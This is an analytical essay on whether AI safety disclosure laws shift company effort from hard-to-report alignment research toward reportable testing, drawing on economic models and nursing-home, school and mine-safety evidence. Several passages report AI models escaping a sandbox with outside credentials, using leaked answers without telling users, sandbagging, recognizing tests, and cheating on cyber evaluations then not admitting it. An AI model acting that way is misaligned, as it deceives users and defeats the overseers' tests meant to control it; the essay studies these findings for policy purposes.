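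The effects of training research can still appear in a model's results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and gave them tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Better alignment training could naturally explain much of this drop. But the percentages measure each model as a whole, so they don't show which change in training caused the drop, or whether a project from two years earlier made that change possible.

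To isolate the effect of one change, the company would have to train the same model twice, with and without it. A second full-sized training run would be very expensive, and the company would have little other use for the second model. Researchers can run the comparison on a small model and may get a clear number, but it would measure the effect on that model, not on the large one the transparency report covers.

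Training methods are also harder to report because a company that described a successful one in full would be giving it to its competitors. The public could benefit greatly, since the competitors' models might become safer too, but that gives the company little reason to publish.

Measurements of a model's tendencies are far easier to report than work to improve them. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks for which someone had left the solution in the files, and found that it used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Anthropic also ran a public 904-prompt test of honesty under pressure, on which Mythos 5.1 did worse than other recent Claude models. Each result is a number with a unit, describes a single model, and was ready at release. If reporting duties do favor some work, tests of tendencies might benefit almost as much as tests of capabilities. Researchers trying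 to find out why models behave as they do and how to change that behavior would have the most to lose.

### Audits with a known answer

An interpretability audit is hard to score because nobody knows the right answer. If the auditors find no hidden goal, either the model has none or they missed it. Researchers can get around this by giving a model a hidden goal themselves. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 and had teams search for the goal. Because the researchers knew what it was, they could mark each team's conclusion right or wrong.

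The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has also used this kind of exercise, called an auditing game. In December 2025 it published the results of one that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

Readers can use a method's score in an auditing game to estimate how likely a real model is to have a hidden goal after a clean audit. Suppose a method finds the planted goal in 80% of models that have one and raises a false alarm for 10% of models that don't. Before the audit, a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model has a hidden goal. The chance that it has one and the audit misses it is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. The chance that it has none and the audit comes back clean is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. After a clean result, the chance of a hidden goal is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 85.5), or about 1.2%.

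If the method finds only 20% of planted goals, the same calculation gives about 4.5%, so the reader has learned almost nothing from the audit. The figures are invented, but in both cases the company could truthfully publish "our audit found no hidden goal". Without a detection rate, readers can't tell which kind of audit it ran.

The games can't fully establish how well a method would find a goal that develops by accident in ordinary training, because a goal that researchers plant may be easier or harder to find. The games also score the method rather than the new model, so a company would have to report both how well the method did in the games and what it found in the new model. That is more complicated than reporting a test score and a threshold, but it would fit in a paragraph.

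### When a clean score misleads

Reportable results are not always informative, partly because a model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's 2026 risk report, in which the company says its models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe and concedes that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. Anthropic has tried to make its tests more realistic, for example by basing scenarios on real internal transcripts.

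Evaluation awareness is a problem for tests of propensity, because a model that knows it is being tested only has to behave well until the test is over. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real settings harder to predict. Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox results could therefore come from the model recognizing the test. To explain the whole fall, recognition would have had to prevent about 92% of the escapes that a model like Mythos 5 would have made. Better training may well account for most of the change, but the published percentages aren't enough to determine how much.

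Capability tests are vulnerable too, since a model that recognizes one could sandbag, or deliberately underperform. In September Anthropic had another model grade 800 random transcripts from its biology and cyber tests for signs of sandbagging, and none scored above 1 out of 10. Anthropic describes the check as lightweight, and a model that was good at hiding its intentions might pass it.

Scores can also be too high. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports on AISI's tests of five leading models, each run 475 times. All five tried to cheat, for example by looking up answers online or probing the testing software. When AISI asked about it, the models' answers identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds, since its monitor may have missed some attempts. More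 capable models didn't cheat more often, and AISI thinks the behavior depends more on how developers trained and aligned a model. If so, a capability score partly depends on the model's propensities, and evaluators need to understand those before they can trust the score.

In December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. Developers could therefore find a score just as easy to publish as before, even though readers would have less reason to trust it.

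### Unreported or not yet reliable

A more innocent explanation for why some safety work goes unreported is that nobody knows yet whether it works. Stelling and colleagues looked at companies' plans for dealing with loss of control and typically found descriptions of open research directions instead of finished safeguards. A company that left an unproven interpretability method out of its framework might be using good judgment, since presenting the method's findings as settled would mislead the public.

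Unreliability can't be the whole explanation, though, because companies also publish results from capability tests they doubt. Anthropic included the DNA screening test in its September card for completeness, while explaining why it planned to drop the test. It also included the audit of the model's internals despite the audit's limits, so in that document at least, doubts about a method didn't keep out either kind of work.

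Auditing games are one way to tell the two explanations apart. If a method repeatedly finds planted goals and rarely raises false alarms, a company can no longer justify omitting it from reports on the grounds that it is unreliable, and legibility bias becomes a more plausible explanation. Omitting the method is not evidence of bias if it keeps missing the goals.

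## How a reporting duty can shift effort, and when the shift does harm

Even if a company can easily report its capability tests, it has no reason to run more of them unless someone rewards it for doing so. Fines only enforce a minimum. If a company's framework promises ten tests and the company has run all ten, the law gives it no reason to run an eleventh. Any reward for running more has to come from the people who read the reports.

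### Who could reward reported work

Regulators choose which companies to question as well as which to fine, so a company with many test results on file might reasonably hope for fewer follow-up questions.

Customers could reward safety work by buying from the companies that do more of it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect companies that pass rigorous outside audits to have an advantage in selling to governments and regulated industries. Without audits, they write, careful companies pay more for safety, while careless ones can make similar claims at lower cost. California requires reports but not audits, so a customer there has less reason to pay extra for a model with an impressive system card.

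Of these audiences, insurers probably fit the argument for legibility bias best, because they need numbers to set a price. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether, and that audits could supply the standardized, quantifiable data insurers lack. An insurer could use the rate of successful attacks on a model's safeguards far more easily than a promising theory of how models acquire goals. Investors have some of the same needs, though they can also hire experts to review a company's research.

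Organizations that grade AI companies can also give credit for more testing. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, partly for its "broader evaluation suite". But OpenAI still ranked behind Anthropic overall, and little of the credit for testing may reach the public through the press. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with broken promises. The index's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger levels.

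A company can also score well on its documents but poorly overall. When Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written frameworks in 2025, xAI tied with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft for the top transparency score, 75%. The following July, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade overall.

Charnock and colleagues point out that disclosure can reassure a company's board members and safety staff, and that developers may want outsiders to see them as "best in class". Disclosure may or may not attract recruits. A researcher who wants to work on alignment will probably care more about a company's research than about the length of its system cards, so competition for that researcher rewards companies for work the law doesn't require.

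Disclosure can also hurt a company. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may attract unwelcome scrutiny if it discloses that its models work with little human oversight. A company that runs more tests may also find more problems that it then has to publish. If the bad publicity outweighs the credit for testing, a disclosure duty discourages testing, and alignment research might even benefit.

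### The economics of measuring part of a job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyzed what happens when an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks. When a worker has several tasks, a bonus affects how they divide their attention as well as how hard they work. Economists had mostly studied workers with a single task, for whom a bonus just increases effort.

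One of the paper's examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the outcome depends on whether work on one task makes the other harder or easier for the teacher. If an hour spent on basic skills leaves a teacher with less energy for everything else, the tasks are substitutes, and a bonus for test scores reduces the other teaching. But if the hour makes the other teaching easier, perhaps because students who read well are easier to teach to write, the tasks are complements and the bonus helps both.

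The paper's most extreme result concerns home renovation, where homeowners rarely offer contractors a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and miserable. In the model, the contractor has one pool of effort and can spend it equally easily on speed or on care. The homeowner can measure speed but not care, and a job done with no care is worthless. Any bonus for speed leads the contractor to put all effort into speed, so the homeowner does better to pay a fixed fee.

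The fixed fee works only because the contractor will do some good work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people may enjoy working up to some limit. That is also a fair assumption about AI companies, which were doing alignment research before any law rewarded or required safety work.

The analogy is imperfect, though, because the homeowner knows what a bonus would do and can decide not to offer one. An AI company's rewards come from customers, insurers, reviewers and officials who act separately. None of them is responsible for the combined effect, and nobody can lower the total reward for testing if it is too high.

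### A worked example

A small version of the model shows how much the interaction between tasks matters. Let *a* be a company's effort on reportable work and *b* its effort on work that is hard to report. Each unit of either brings the company an intrinsic reward *v*, such as fewer accidents or the satisfaction of doing something its staff believe in. Disclosure adds *r* to the reward for each unit of *a*. The company's cost is:

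(a² + b²)/2 + g·a·b

The squares mean that each additional unit of work costs more than the one before. The number *g* lies between −1 and 1. Doing more of one kind of work makes the other more expensive when *g* is positive and cheaper when *g* is negative.

The company expands each kind of work until the next unit would cost as much as it brings in:

a + g·b = v + r

b + g·a = v

Solving these two equations with and without *r* shows that disclosure raises reportable work by r/(1 − g²) and changes hard-to-report work, *b*, by −g·r/(1 − g²). So *b* falls only if *g* is positive. The table uses v = 1 and r = 0.5.

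| Interaction between the tasks | Reportable work, before → after | Hard-to-report work, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (g = 0.5) | 0.67 → 1.33 | 0.67 → 0.33 |
| They don't affect each other (g = 0) | 1 → 1.5 | 1 → 1 |
| They help each other (g = −0.5) | 2 → 2.67 | 2 → 2.33 |

The same reward halves the hard-to-report work in the top row, does not change it in the middle row and increases it in the bottom row. The starting levels differ between rows because a company does more of both kinds of work when each makes the other easier, so only the changes within a row matter.

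In the top row, the company's total safety effort rises by 25%, from 1.33 to 1.67, even though its hard-to-report work falls by half. The company could truthfully announce that it had expanded its safety work since the law took effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells a base model to firms that build on it, and finds that requiring the company to invest a minimum amount in safety does not reduce total investment, though too strict a requirement could drive the company out of the market. This finding is reassuring about total investment, but not about how companies divide it.

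A larger reward does more damage, up to a point. With g = 0.5, hard-to-report work reaches zero when the reward *r* equals the intrinsic reward *v*. With g = 0.1, *r* would have to be nine times *v*. A company that believes in its research and can keep it fairly separate from testing is therefore unlikely to abandon it for good publicity.

### What makes the two kinds of work compete

The most obvious reason the two kinds of work compete is that they need the same people. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, an organization that builds tools for evaluating AI, writes in *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* that METR often spends months of staff time on a single set of evaluations. Its staff have to measure how well people do on the same tasks, run many trials, and study the results by hand to understand why an AI agent succeeded or failed. Someone who is good at explaining why an AI agent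 failed would also be useful on an alignment team.

Both kinds of work also need computing power. Charnock and colleagues say that complex tests of AI agents use a lot of it and are hard to run reliably. But they doubt that regularly reporting two such tests would be too burdensome, because companies already publish the scores when they release a model. If a company would have run a test anyway, reporting the result adds little to the competition for computing power.

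Management time may be the scarcest resource that reporting and safety research compete for. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model early so that it can launch on schedule. A missing transparency report can delay a launch, while a late research project usually can't, so an executive who has to make decisions about both at the same time will probably deal with the report first.

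Companies can reduce the competition between tasks by assigning them to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, with strong rewards only for the first job. An AI company could similarly give its evaluation and alignment teams separate staff and computing budgets. Then pressure for more test results would fall mostly on people who were already running tests. But the teams would still share executives, and the company would have to choose which team to expand next year.

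But evaluations can also help researchers by showing them what to work on. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes tested models before release and found safety issues that developers then fixed. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave these institutes access to unpublished versions of their classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs. The testers found ways around the classifiers, including "universal jailbreaks", which get past safeguards on many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards.

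These cases are good evidence that testing leads to better safeguards, but weaker evidence that it leads to more alignment research. A company can respond to a jailbreak by improving a filter without learning anything about the model's goals. Tests of propensity are more likely to lead to alignment research. When Anthropic finds that a model uses leaked answers without telling the user, its alignment researchers have a specific failure to explain. Evaluation awareness gives companies another reason to fund this research.

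The effect of testing on research may also change over time. In the last month before a release, the hours an interpretability researcher spends on the system card are taken from research. A year later, the same researcher may be working on a problem that the tests revealed. Someone who looked only at the month before release would conclude that testing displaces research, but might conclude the opposite after looking at the following year.

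### When the budget is fixed

In the example so far, the company can increase its total effort if the reward is high enough. If it instead has a fixed number of safety staff, each additional unit of reportable work replaces one unit of hard-to-report work, whatever the value of *g*.

With a fixed total, *g* affects only how far the company shifts effort toward reportable work, and the gap between *a* and *b* becomes r/(1 − g). If g = 0.5 and the total stays at 1.33, reportable work rises from 0.67 to 1.17 and hard-to-report work falls from 0.67 to 0.17, a bigger fall than when the total could change. If g = −0.5 and the total stays at 4, hard-to-report work falls from 2 to 1.83, whereas it rose to 2.33 when the company could expand. So a fixed budget can cause displacement even when testing makes research easier.

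Few leading AI companies have a fixed budget in money, but their supply of experienced researchers may be fixed in the short term. It takes years to train an experienced interpretability researcher, and a company can't hire twenty more in the month before a launch. The fixed-budget case therefore probably describes a few weeks better than a few years, and a small company better than a rich one.

Most people who worry about legibility bias also seem to have this version in mind. The claim that "every hour spent on compliance is an hour not spent on research" is true by definition if total hours are fixed. Otherwise, it is a prediction about *g* that could be wrong.

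### When managers mistake the measure for the goal

The example also assumes that the company's priorities stay the same. But managers may start to treat the published score as if it were safety. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, call this surrogation, which is when people forget that a measure only represents a goal and act as though it were the goal.

A manager has surrogated if they sincerely believe that the model is safe because every score is below its threshold. Such a manager will see less point in paying for research that doesn't change the scores. A manager who improves the testing to please customers, while knowing that a virology score is a rough guide to danger, is responding to a reward instead.

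In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found surrogation strongest when managers' pay depended on a single measure, and weaker when it depended on several measures of the same goal. A disclosure law doesn't set anyone's pay, but a later experimental study, *Surrogation*, found that managers treated a measure as the goal even when their pay didn't depend on it. The study also supports the explanation that this takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal distinct. If this holds in AI companies, a duty to publish scores could change priorities even if no customer or journalist ever read the scores.

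In the example, surrogation lowers the intrinsic reward for hard-to-report work. Suppose it falls from 1 to 0.8 and disclosure brings no outside reward. With g = 0.5, hard-to-report work falls from 0.67 to 0.4. Even with g = 0, it falls from 1 to 0.8. So the usual defense, that a company can hire more testers and leave its researchers alone, doesn't help if its managers no longer see why the research matters.

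The effect may be milder in practice. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found that managers who had helped to choose a strategy surrogated less. SB 53 lets companies write their own frameworks, so the people who chose the thresholds may remember why they are imperfect, though successors who inherit a list of numbers may not. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) reports an experiment on product innovation in which a flexible system of measures reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and investing in one thing meant giving up another. AI development has both features, and Anthropic showed this kind of flexibility when it dropped a DNA screening test it no longer trusted.

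Businesses that have had trouble with a measure often respond by adding others. After a fraud scandal, the bank Wells Fargo began judging its strategy by several customer-focused measures instead of emphasizing one, according to the NC State ERM Initiative's *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy*. Critics of measurement generally don't want to abolish it either. The historian Jerry Muller, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, objects only to excessive and inappropriate measurement. For a disclosure law, this suggests that a report with twenty capability scores might still encourage managers to equate safety with a lack of dangerous abilities, while one that also covered propensities would make that harder.

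A company's leaders can also care enough about research not to shift effort from it to measured work. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) argues that a firm with a mission can safely offer strong rewards for profit, the better-measured goal, if it hires a manager who cares about the mission for its own sake. Likewise, in the example with g = 0.5 and r = 0.5, raising the intrinsic reward for hard-to-report work from 1 to 1.25 keeps that work at 0.67, while reportable work still rises to 1.17. But this works only while the company has such leaders.

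### When the shift reduces safety

A fall in alignment research doesn't necessarily make anyone less safe, because the additional testing may be worth more than the lost research. Let each unit of reportable work add w(a) to safety and each unit of hard-to-report work add w(b). Multiplying these values by the changes in effort gives the total effect of disclosure:

change in safety = r/(1 − g²) × [w(a) − g·w(b)]

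The first factor is positive whenever disclosure rewards testing, so the shift does net harm only when g·w(b) is greater than w(a). With g = 0.5, a unit of research has to be worth more than twice as much as a unit of testing for the shift to do net harm. With g = 0.1, it has to be worth more than ten times as much. Under a fixed budget, g = 1, so a unit of research only has to be worth more than a unit of testing.

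Holmstrom and Milgrom derived essentially the same condition for an employer. When it holds, the employer does best by penalizing the measurable task, even though the task is useful, because the employee would otherwise neglect other work. Someone who is confident that disclosure does net harm would have to accept something close to fining AI companies for testing their models, which no one proposes.

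The condition can also identify what two people disagree about. Suppose both believe that a unit of alignment research is worth three times as much as a unit of testing. One thinks the two kinds of work compete strongly, with g = 0.5, and concludes that the law does harm. The other thinks they compete weakly, with g = 0.3, and concludes that it helps, because 0.3 × 3 is less than 1. Since they already agree on the relative value of alignment research, they need evidence about how companies divide staff and computing power, or about what happened in other industries that had to report part of their performance.

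The value of more testing also depends on how much a company already does. A company that has never checked whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon would learn a lot from its first test, while one that already runs thirty biology tests would learn much less from another. A law that shifts every company's effort toward testing could therefore improve safety at a careless company and reduce it at a careful one. If the careful companies also build the most dangerous models, the average change in safety across companies would hide the harm.

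Rewarding a test can make it less informative. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, applies the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that once people know how they will be judged, they aim for the measure instead of what it was supposed to track. The essay notes that AI companies compete on increasingly public tests, and that models can learn to do well on a test without becoming safer. In the example, w(a) would then fall as *r* rises, and a shift that was harmless when the reward was small could become harmful.

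Published results can also be worth more than their value in the formula, because they help people outside the company. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors who work with several developers to notice patterns and pass on safeguards that work. A competitor or regulator might still learn of a risk from a test result that one company already knew privately. But published alignment research also helps other companies, so w(b) should include that benefit too.

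Alignment research could suffer, and so could monitoring after release. Issues in Science and Technology cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which found that testing before release gets far more resources and attention than monitoring afterwards. A company that moved staff from monitoring to pre-release testing might make its models less safe even if it left its alignment team untouched.

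### Could solving visible problems make things worse?

All of this assumes that reported work does some good. Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, argued in November 2025 that some of it may do harm. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai uses "legible" to describe problems rather than methods. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy a model until it seems solved. They may well deploy a model with an illegible problem unsolved, because such a problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot.

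Dai argues that solving a legible problem sooner can lead a company to release a model before illegible problems are solved. Suppose a company won't release a very powerful model until it has solved a legible problem, such as the model's willingness to help terrorists. At the current pace this will take two years, and a few researchers working on an illegible problem will finish in eighteen months, before the release. If the company puts more people on the legible problem and solves it in one year, the model comes out six months before the illegible problem is solved. Dai concludes that, for anyone concerned with risks to humanity's survival, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value.

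If that is right, w(a) can be negative, and the condition for harm becomes much easier to meet. With a negative w(a), disclosure would do harm even if testing and research didn't compete at all. Disclosure could still do good if reported work made research a lot easier. For example, if g = −0.5, w(a) = −0.3 and w(b) = 1, the gain from more research outweighs the harm from more reported work. But a defender of the laws would have to show that reported work helps research that much.

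The argument applies more clearly to safeguards than to evaluations, because a filter that stops a model from helping with weapons removes an obstacle to release, while a test that finds an unexpected danger creates one. Dai thinks that making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it. By the same reasoning, a law that led companies to discover and publish unfamiliar problems would be very valuable. For evaluations, the worry is mainly about tests that find no familiar dangers in a model and so make leaders more comfortable releasing it.

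Several commenters on the post doubted that developers wait for legible problems to be solved. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies to deploy a system even if everyone could see a 20% chance of catastrophic problems. If companies will release their models anyway, solving a legible problem makes those models safer without bringing the release forward.

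Dai responded by restricting the argument to problems that are likely to delay deployment, which makes it narrower but easier to defend. Biological weapons may be one such problem, since several companies added safeguards in 2025 because of test results. Dai's argument depends on whether those companies would have held their models back if the safeguards hadn't been ready, which is hard to know. According to another reply, Anthropic would be very unlikely to delay a model because the document describing how it should behave was mediocre, so improving that document wouldn't bring deployment forward and may reduce the risk.

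Others objected that legibility comes in degrees, and that working on a problem leaders half understand may be a good way to help them understand it fully. One respondent added that researchers make the most progress on problems that are already legible, because they can run experiments on them, for instance by building models with the flaw they want to study. On this view, the best time to work on a danger may be just after it becomes visible. Dai had partly anticipated this in a footnote, paraphrasing the researcher Paul Christiano's argument that researchers sometimes need to solve a more legible problem, such as aligning current models, before they can solve a less legible one.

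Another respondent agreed that work on legible problems can do harm but disagreed about how. Their main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They thought this kind of progress often makes the less visible problems worse. If so, delaying the release wouldn't remove the harm, because the harm would be in the model. But this objection applies to particular training methods and has little bearing on tests that don't change the model.

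Steinhardt makes the most direct case for measurement, though not in reply to Dai, arguing that governments can't regulate what they can't measure. Once satellites could trace methane leaks to particular oil and gas operators, the operators began repairing major leaks within days, and the European Union later required satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. Repeatable tests of fuel efficiency similarly made American fuel-economy standards possible. Steinhardt thinks that public measures of deception and similar behavior could put similar pressure on AI companies, and that the EU's AI Act and SB 53 will be hard to enforce without reproducible tests. One reply to Dai makes a related point about security: if attacks on models keep defeating the defenses, publishing the results strengthens the case for caution.

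The methane case worked because a bad measurement had consequences for the operator. Under SB 53, a worrying test result delays a release mainly if the company's own framework promises a delay, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that four leading companies had weakened or dropped their promises to pause. This makes measurement less likely to slow companies down. It also weakens Dai's argument, because if failing a test doesn't delay a release, passing it can't make the release happen sooner.

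## What happened when other industries had to report only part of their performance

A reporting duty may take effort away from unreported work, depending on how the two kinds of work affect each other. There is little evidence about this from inside AI companies, but economists have more from nursing homes, schools and mines. In each case, a rule tied publicity or penalties to one part of an organization's performance while someone kept records of another part, so researchers could track both.

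### Nursing homes

In April 2002, the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) began publishing quality scores for nursing homes in six states, and in November it extended the program nationwide. The scores described residents' health, such as the share who were confined to bed or needed help with daily activities. Inspectors also checked each home once a year on roughly 190 points, many about residents' quality of life or how the home was run, and issued a citation for each point that fell below a minimum standard. Anyone could look up these citations, but they were hard to compare, so "unreported" care here means care that took more effort to find out about.

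Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that nursing homes improved on the quality measures that CMS reported and got worse on the ones it didn't. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they put into care, so they seem to have shifted effort to the reported measures rather than reduced it overall. Consumer demand also began to respond to the published scores, which gave homes a reason to improve them.

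Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* used inspections of 5,434 nursing homes between January and September 2002 to compare the change after April in the six pilot states with the change in other states over the same months. In the pilot states, the share of residents with bladder and bowel problems fell by about 1 percentage point, from an average of 4.6%. The share confined to bed also fell, but three other reported measures hardly changed. Lu thinks some of these were too hard to improve, since even excellent nursing can't make an immobile resident independent. Inspectors also issued about 1.2 more citations per visit in the pilot states.

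Nearly all the extra citations were for quality of life and administration. Clinical care that CMS didn't report barely changed. Lu tentatively suggests that unreported clinical care competes with reported care for nurses' time but also benefits from some of the same work, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. For example, a nurse who gets residents out of bed more often may also notice other medical problems sooner, but has less time to make their days pleasant.

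Lu also found that nonprofit homes responded much as for-profit ones did. Nonprofits that relied more on donations were, if anything, more likely to do worse on unreported care. A charitable purpose evidently didn't protect this care, which is a reason to doubt that an AI company's stated mission will protect its alignment research.

Other researchers have found less displacement. Werner, Konetzka and colleagues (2009), in *Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care*, note that reporting may improve the published measures, but its effect on care more broadly remains uncertain. In related work, two of the same researchers found that clinical care left out of the scores improved at nursing homes with high published scores, but stayed the same or got worse at homes with low ones. Another analysis of the staggered rollout, with data from 1999 to 2005, found that the scores were generally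 unrelated to quality or consumer demand, although homes with more local competition improved more.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each researcher counted as unreported care. Lu found declines mostly outside clinical care, which a researcher who looked only at clinical care would miss. Lu's comparison of pilot states also covers at most five months after the scores came out, when homes had little time to hire anyone, while the other researchers followed homes for years. The split between high-scoring and low-scoring homes may also reflect money, since a well-run home with some to spare could improve everything, while a struggling one could only reassign the nurses it had.

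Another weakness of Lu's evidence is that the comparison rests on only six states, even though it includes thousands of homes. Counting citations also gives a badly kept file the same weight as a neglected resident, so the count can't show whether residents were worse off overall. Lu similarly warns that the shift could have been a good use of limited resources if CMS chose the measures that matter most to residents' health.

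Many nursing home administrators also read the scores. *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality* describes a 2004 survey in which 80% of the administrators who replied had looked at their home's first report card. Their response to it depended on whether they thought the scores were valid. However, fewer than half of the administrators surveyed replied, and those who did may have been more interested in the scores than the rest.

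Effort can also shift over time instead of between tasks. A newer working paper, *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nursing homes substantially improved several core aspects of care in response to an inspection, but nearly all the improvement disappeared as soon as the inspection was over. The ratings still predicted which homes were better, so they were of some use to families choosing a home, but they overstated how good the homes were the rest of the year. An AI company that concentrates its safety work in the weeks before a release could create a similar gap between its reported and usual performance.

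CMS later broadened what it published. In 2008 it introduced a five-star rating, which Lu (2023) told a Senate committee relies heavily on inspectors' citations, the same information that had been hard for families to use in 2002.

### Chicago schools

Chicago's rules were much harsher than a disclosure duty. From the 1996–97 school year, students in third, sixth and eighth grade had to reach a minimum score in reading and mathematics on the standardized Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a grade. If fewer than 15% of a school's students met national norms in reading, the city put the school on probation, and its staff could lose their jobs if scores didn't improve. Science and social studies scores didn't affect promotion or probation.

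*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob 2002, published in a journal in 2005) used Chicago's records to follow individual students. By 2000, mathematics scores were about 0.30 standard deviations higher than expected from earlier trends, and reading scores were about 0.20 higher. The mathematics gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. Jacob found similar gains when comparing Chicago with other large Midwestern cities that had no such policy.

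Students also took the Iowa test in science and social studies, which didn't count, so Jacob could compare those subjects with the ones that did. In the grades with usable data, scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in reading, but only 0.08 in science and 0.05 in social studies.

Whether this is displacement depends on what would have happened without the policy. If science scores would have risen by 0.15, the policy reduced that gain by about half. If they would have stayed flat, the policy raised them, perhaps because students who read better also understand their science books better. Jacob's figures don't show which is true, because they compare fourth graders in 1996 and 1997, and eighth graders in 1996 and 1998, with no other city for comparison. Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, an account of the study for general readers, says that smaller classes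 and changes in the student population can also change test scores.

The averages also combine students who gained with students who didn't. In the highest-achieving schools, the strongest students gained 0.07 standard deviations in science, while the weakest gained nothing. Jacob takes this as a sign that schools moved resources away from science and social studies, particularly for weak students.

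Even within the tested subjects, students improved most at what the test rewarded. Chicago students also took a state exam that had lower stakes and put more weight on problem-solving. Their scores on it kept rising but did not jump after the new policy. On identical mathematics questions from the Iowa test, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points for basic skills but only 1.7 points for more complex skills.

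In reading, students improved about equally on every type of question, but they improved most at the end of the test. The share of correct answers rose by 6.7 percentage points there, compared with 3.6 at the beginning. Students had apparently learned to keep trying, which has some value but is different from learning to read better.

Schools also changed which students' scores counted. Many students in special education didn't take the test, or their scores didn't count toward the school's results. By 1998, the share of students in special education had risen by 14 to 24%, depending on the grade, and the increase was concentrated in the lowest-achieving schools. Teachers also held back more students in the grades before those where students had to pass a test. Some of these children may have needed the extra help or the extra year, but the timing suggests schools were also protecting their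 scores.

Later research on No Child Left Behind, the 2002 federal law that extended this kind of testing nationwide, is more encouraging. It compared schools under different amounts of pressure and found neutral or positive effects on students' scores on low-stakes tests in reading, mathematics and science. Untenured teachers in the tested grades worked longer hours, so at least some of the extra effort was not diverted from other teaching.

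### Mine safety

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Congress responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. The section requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their mines' serious safety violations in their financial reports. The federal mine safety agency had been posting the same violations on its website since 2000, so the law publicized information that was already available.

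In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016), Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to report with 23,533 whose owners didn't, using records from 2002 to 2013. After the law, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% at the reporting companies' mines relative to the others, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a week fell by 13%. In coal mines, output per hour of work fell by 7.1%, which raised labor costs by about 0.9% of revenue. The journal version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), also shows fewer citations, fewer injuries and lower productivity.

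Minor citations and injuries fell along with serious citations, even though companies didn't have to include minor citations or non-fatal injuries in their financial reports. The drop in minor citations also makes it less likely that inspectors were just being lenient, because an inspector who downgraded serious violations would have written more minor citations. The law seems to have improved safety itself as well as the published record, and to have reduced production rather than other safety work.

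The comparison isn't perfect, because listed companies may have felt more public anger after the explosion than private ones and might have improved without the law. Christensen and colleagues checked this by looking at an earlier mine safety law, which followed a 2006 disaster and applied to every mine. Listed and private companies responded to that law similarly, which weakens the objection. They also found that reporting companies became somewhat more likely to close their most dangerous mines, which protects miners but isn't evidence of better practice underground.

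The reason the law worked is less clear. Christensen and colleagues point to investors. When a company disclosed that inspectors had found an imminent danger at one of its mines, its share price fell by an average of 0.41% over two days, and mutual funds reduced their holdings. But the average fall was only weakly statistically significant, and *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, a study of coal-mining firms, found no market reaction to the safety disclosures. Another possible reason is that top executives began to pay attention to their companies' safety records once they had to sign off on them every quarter.

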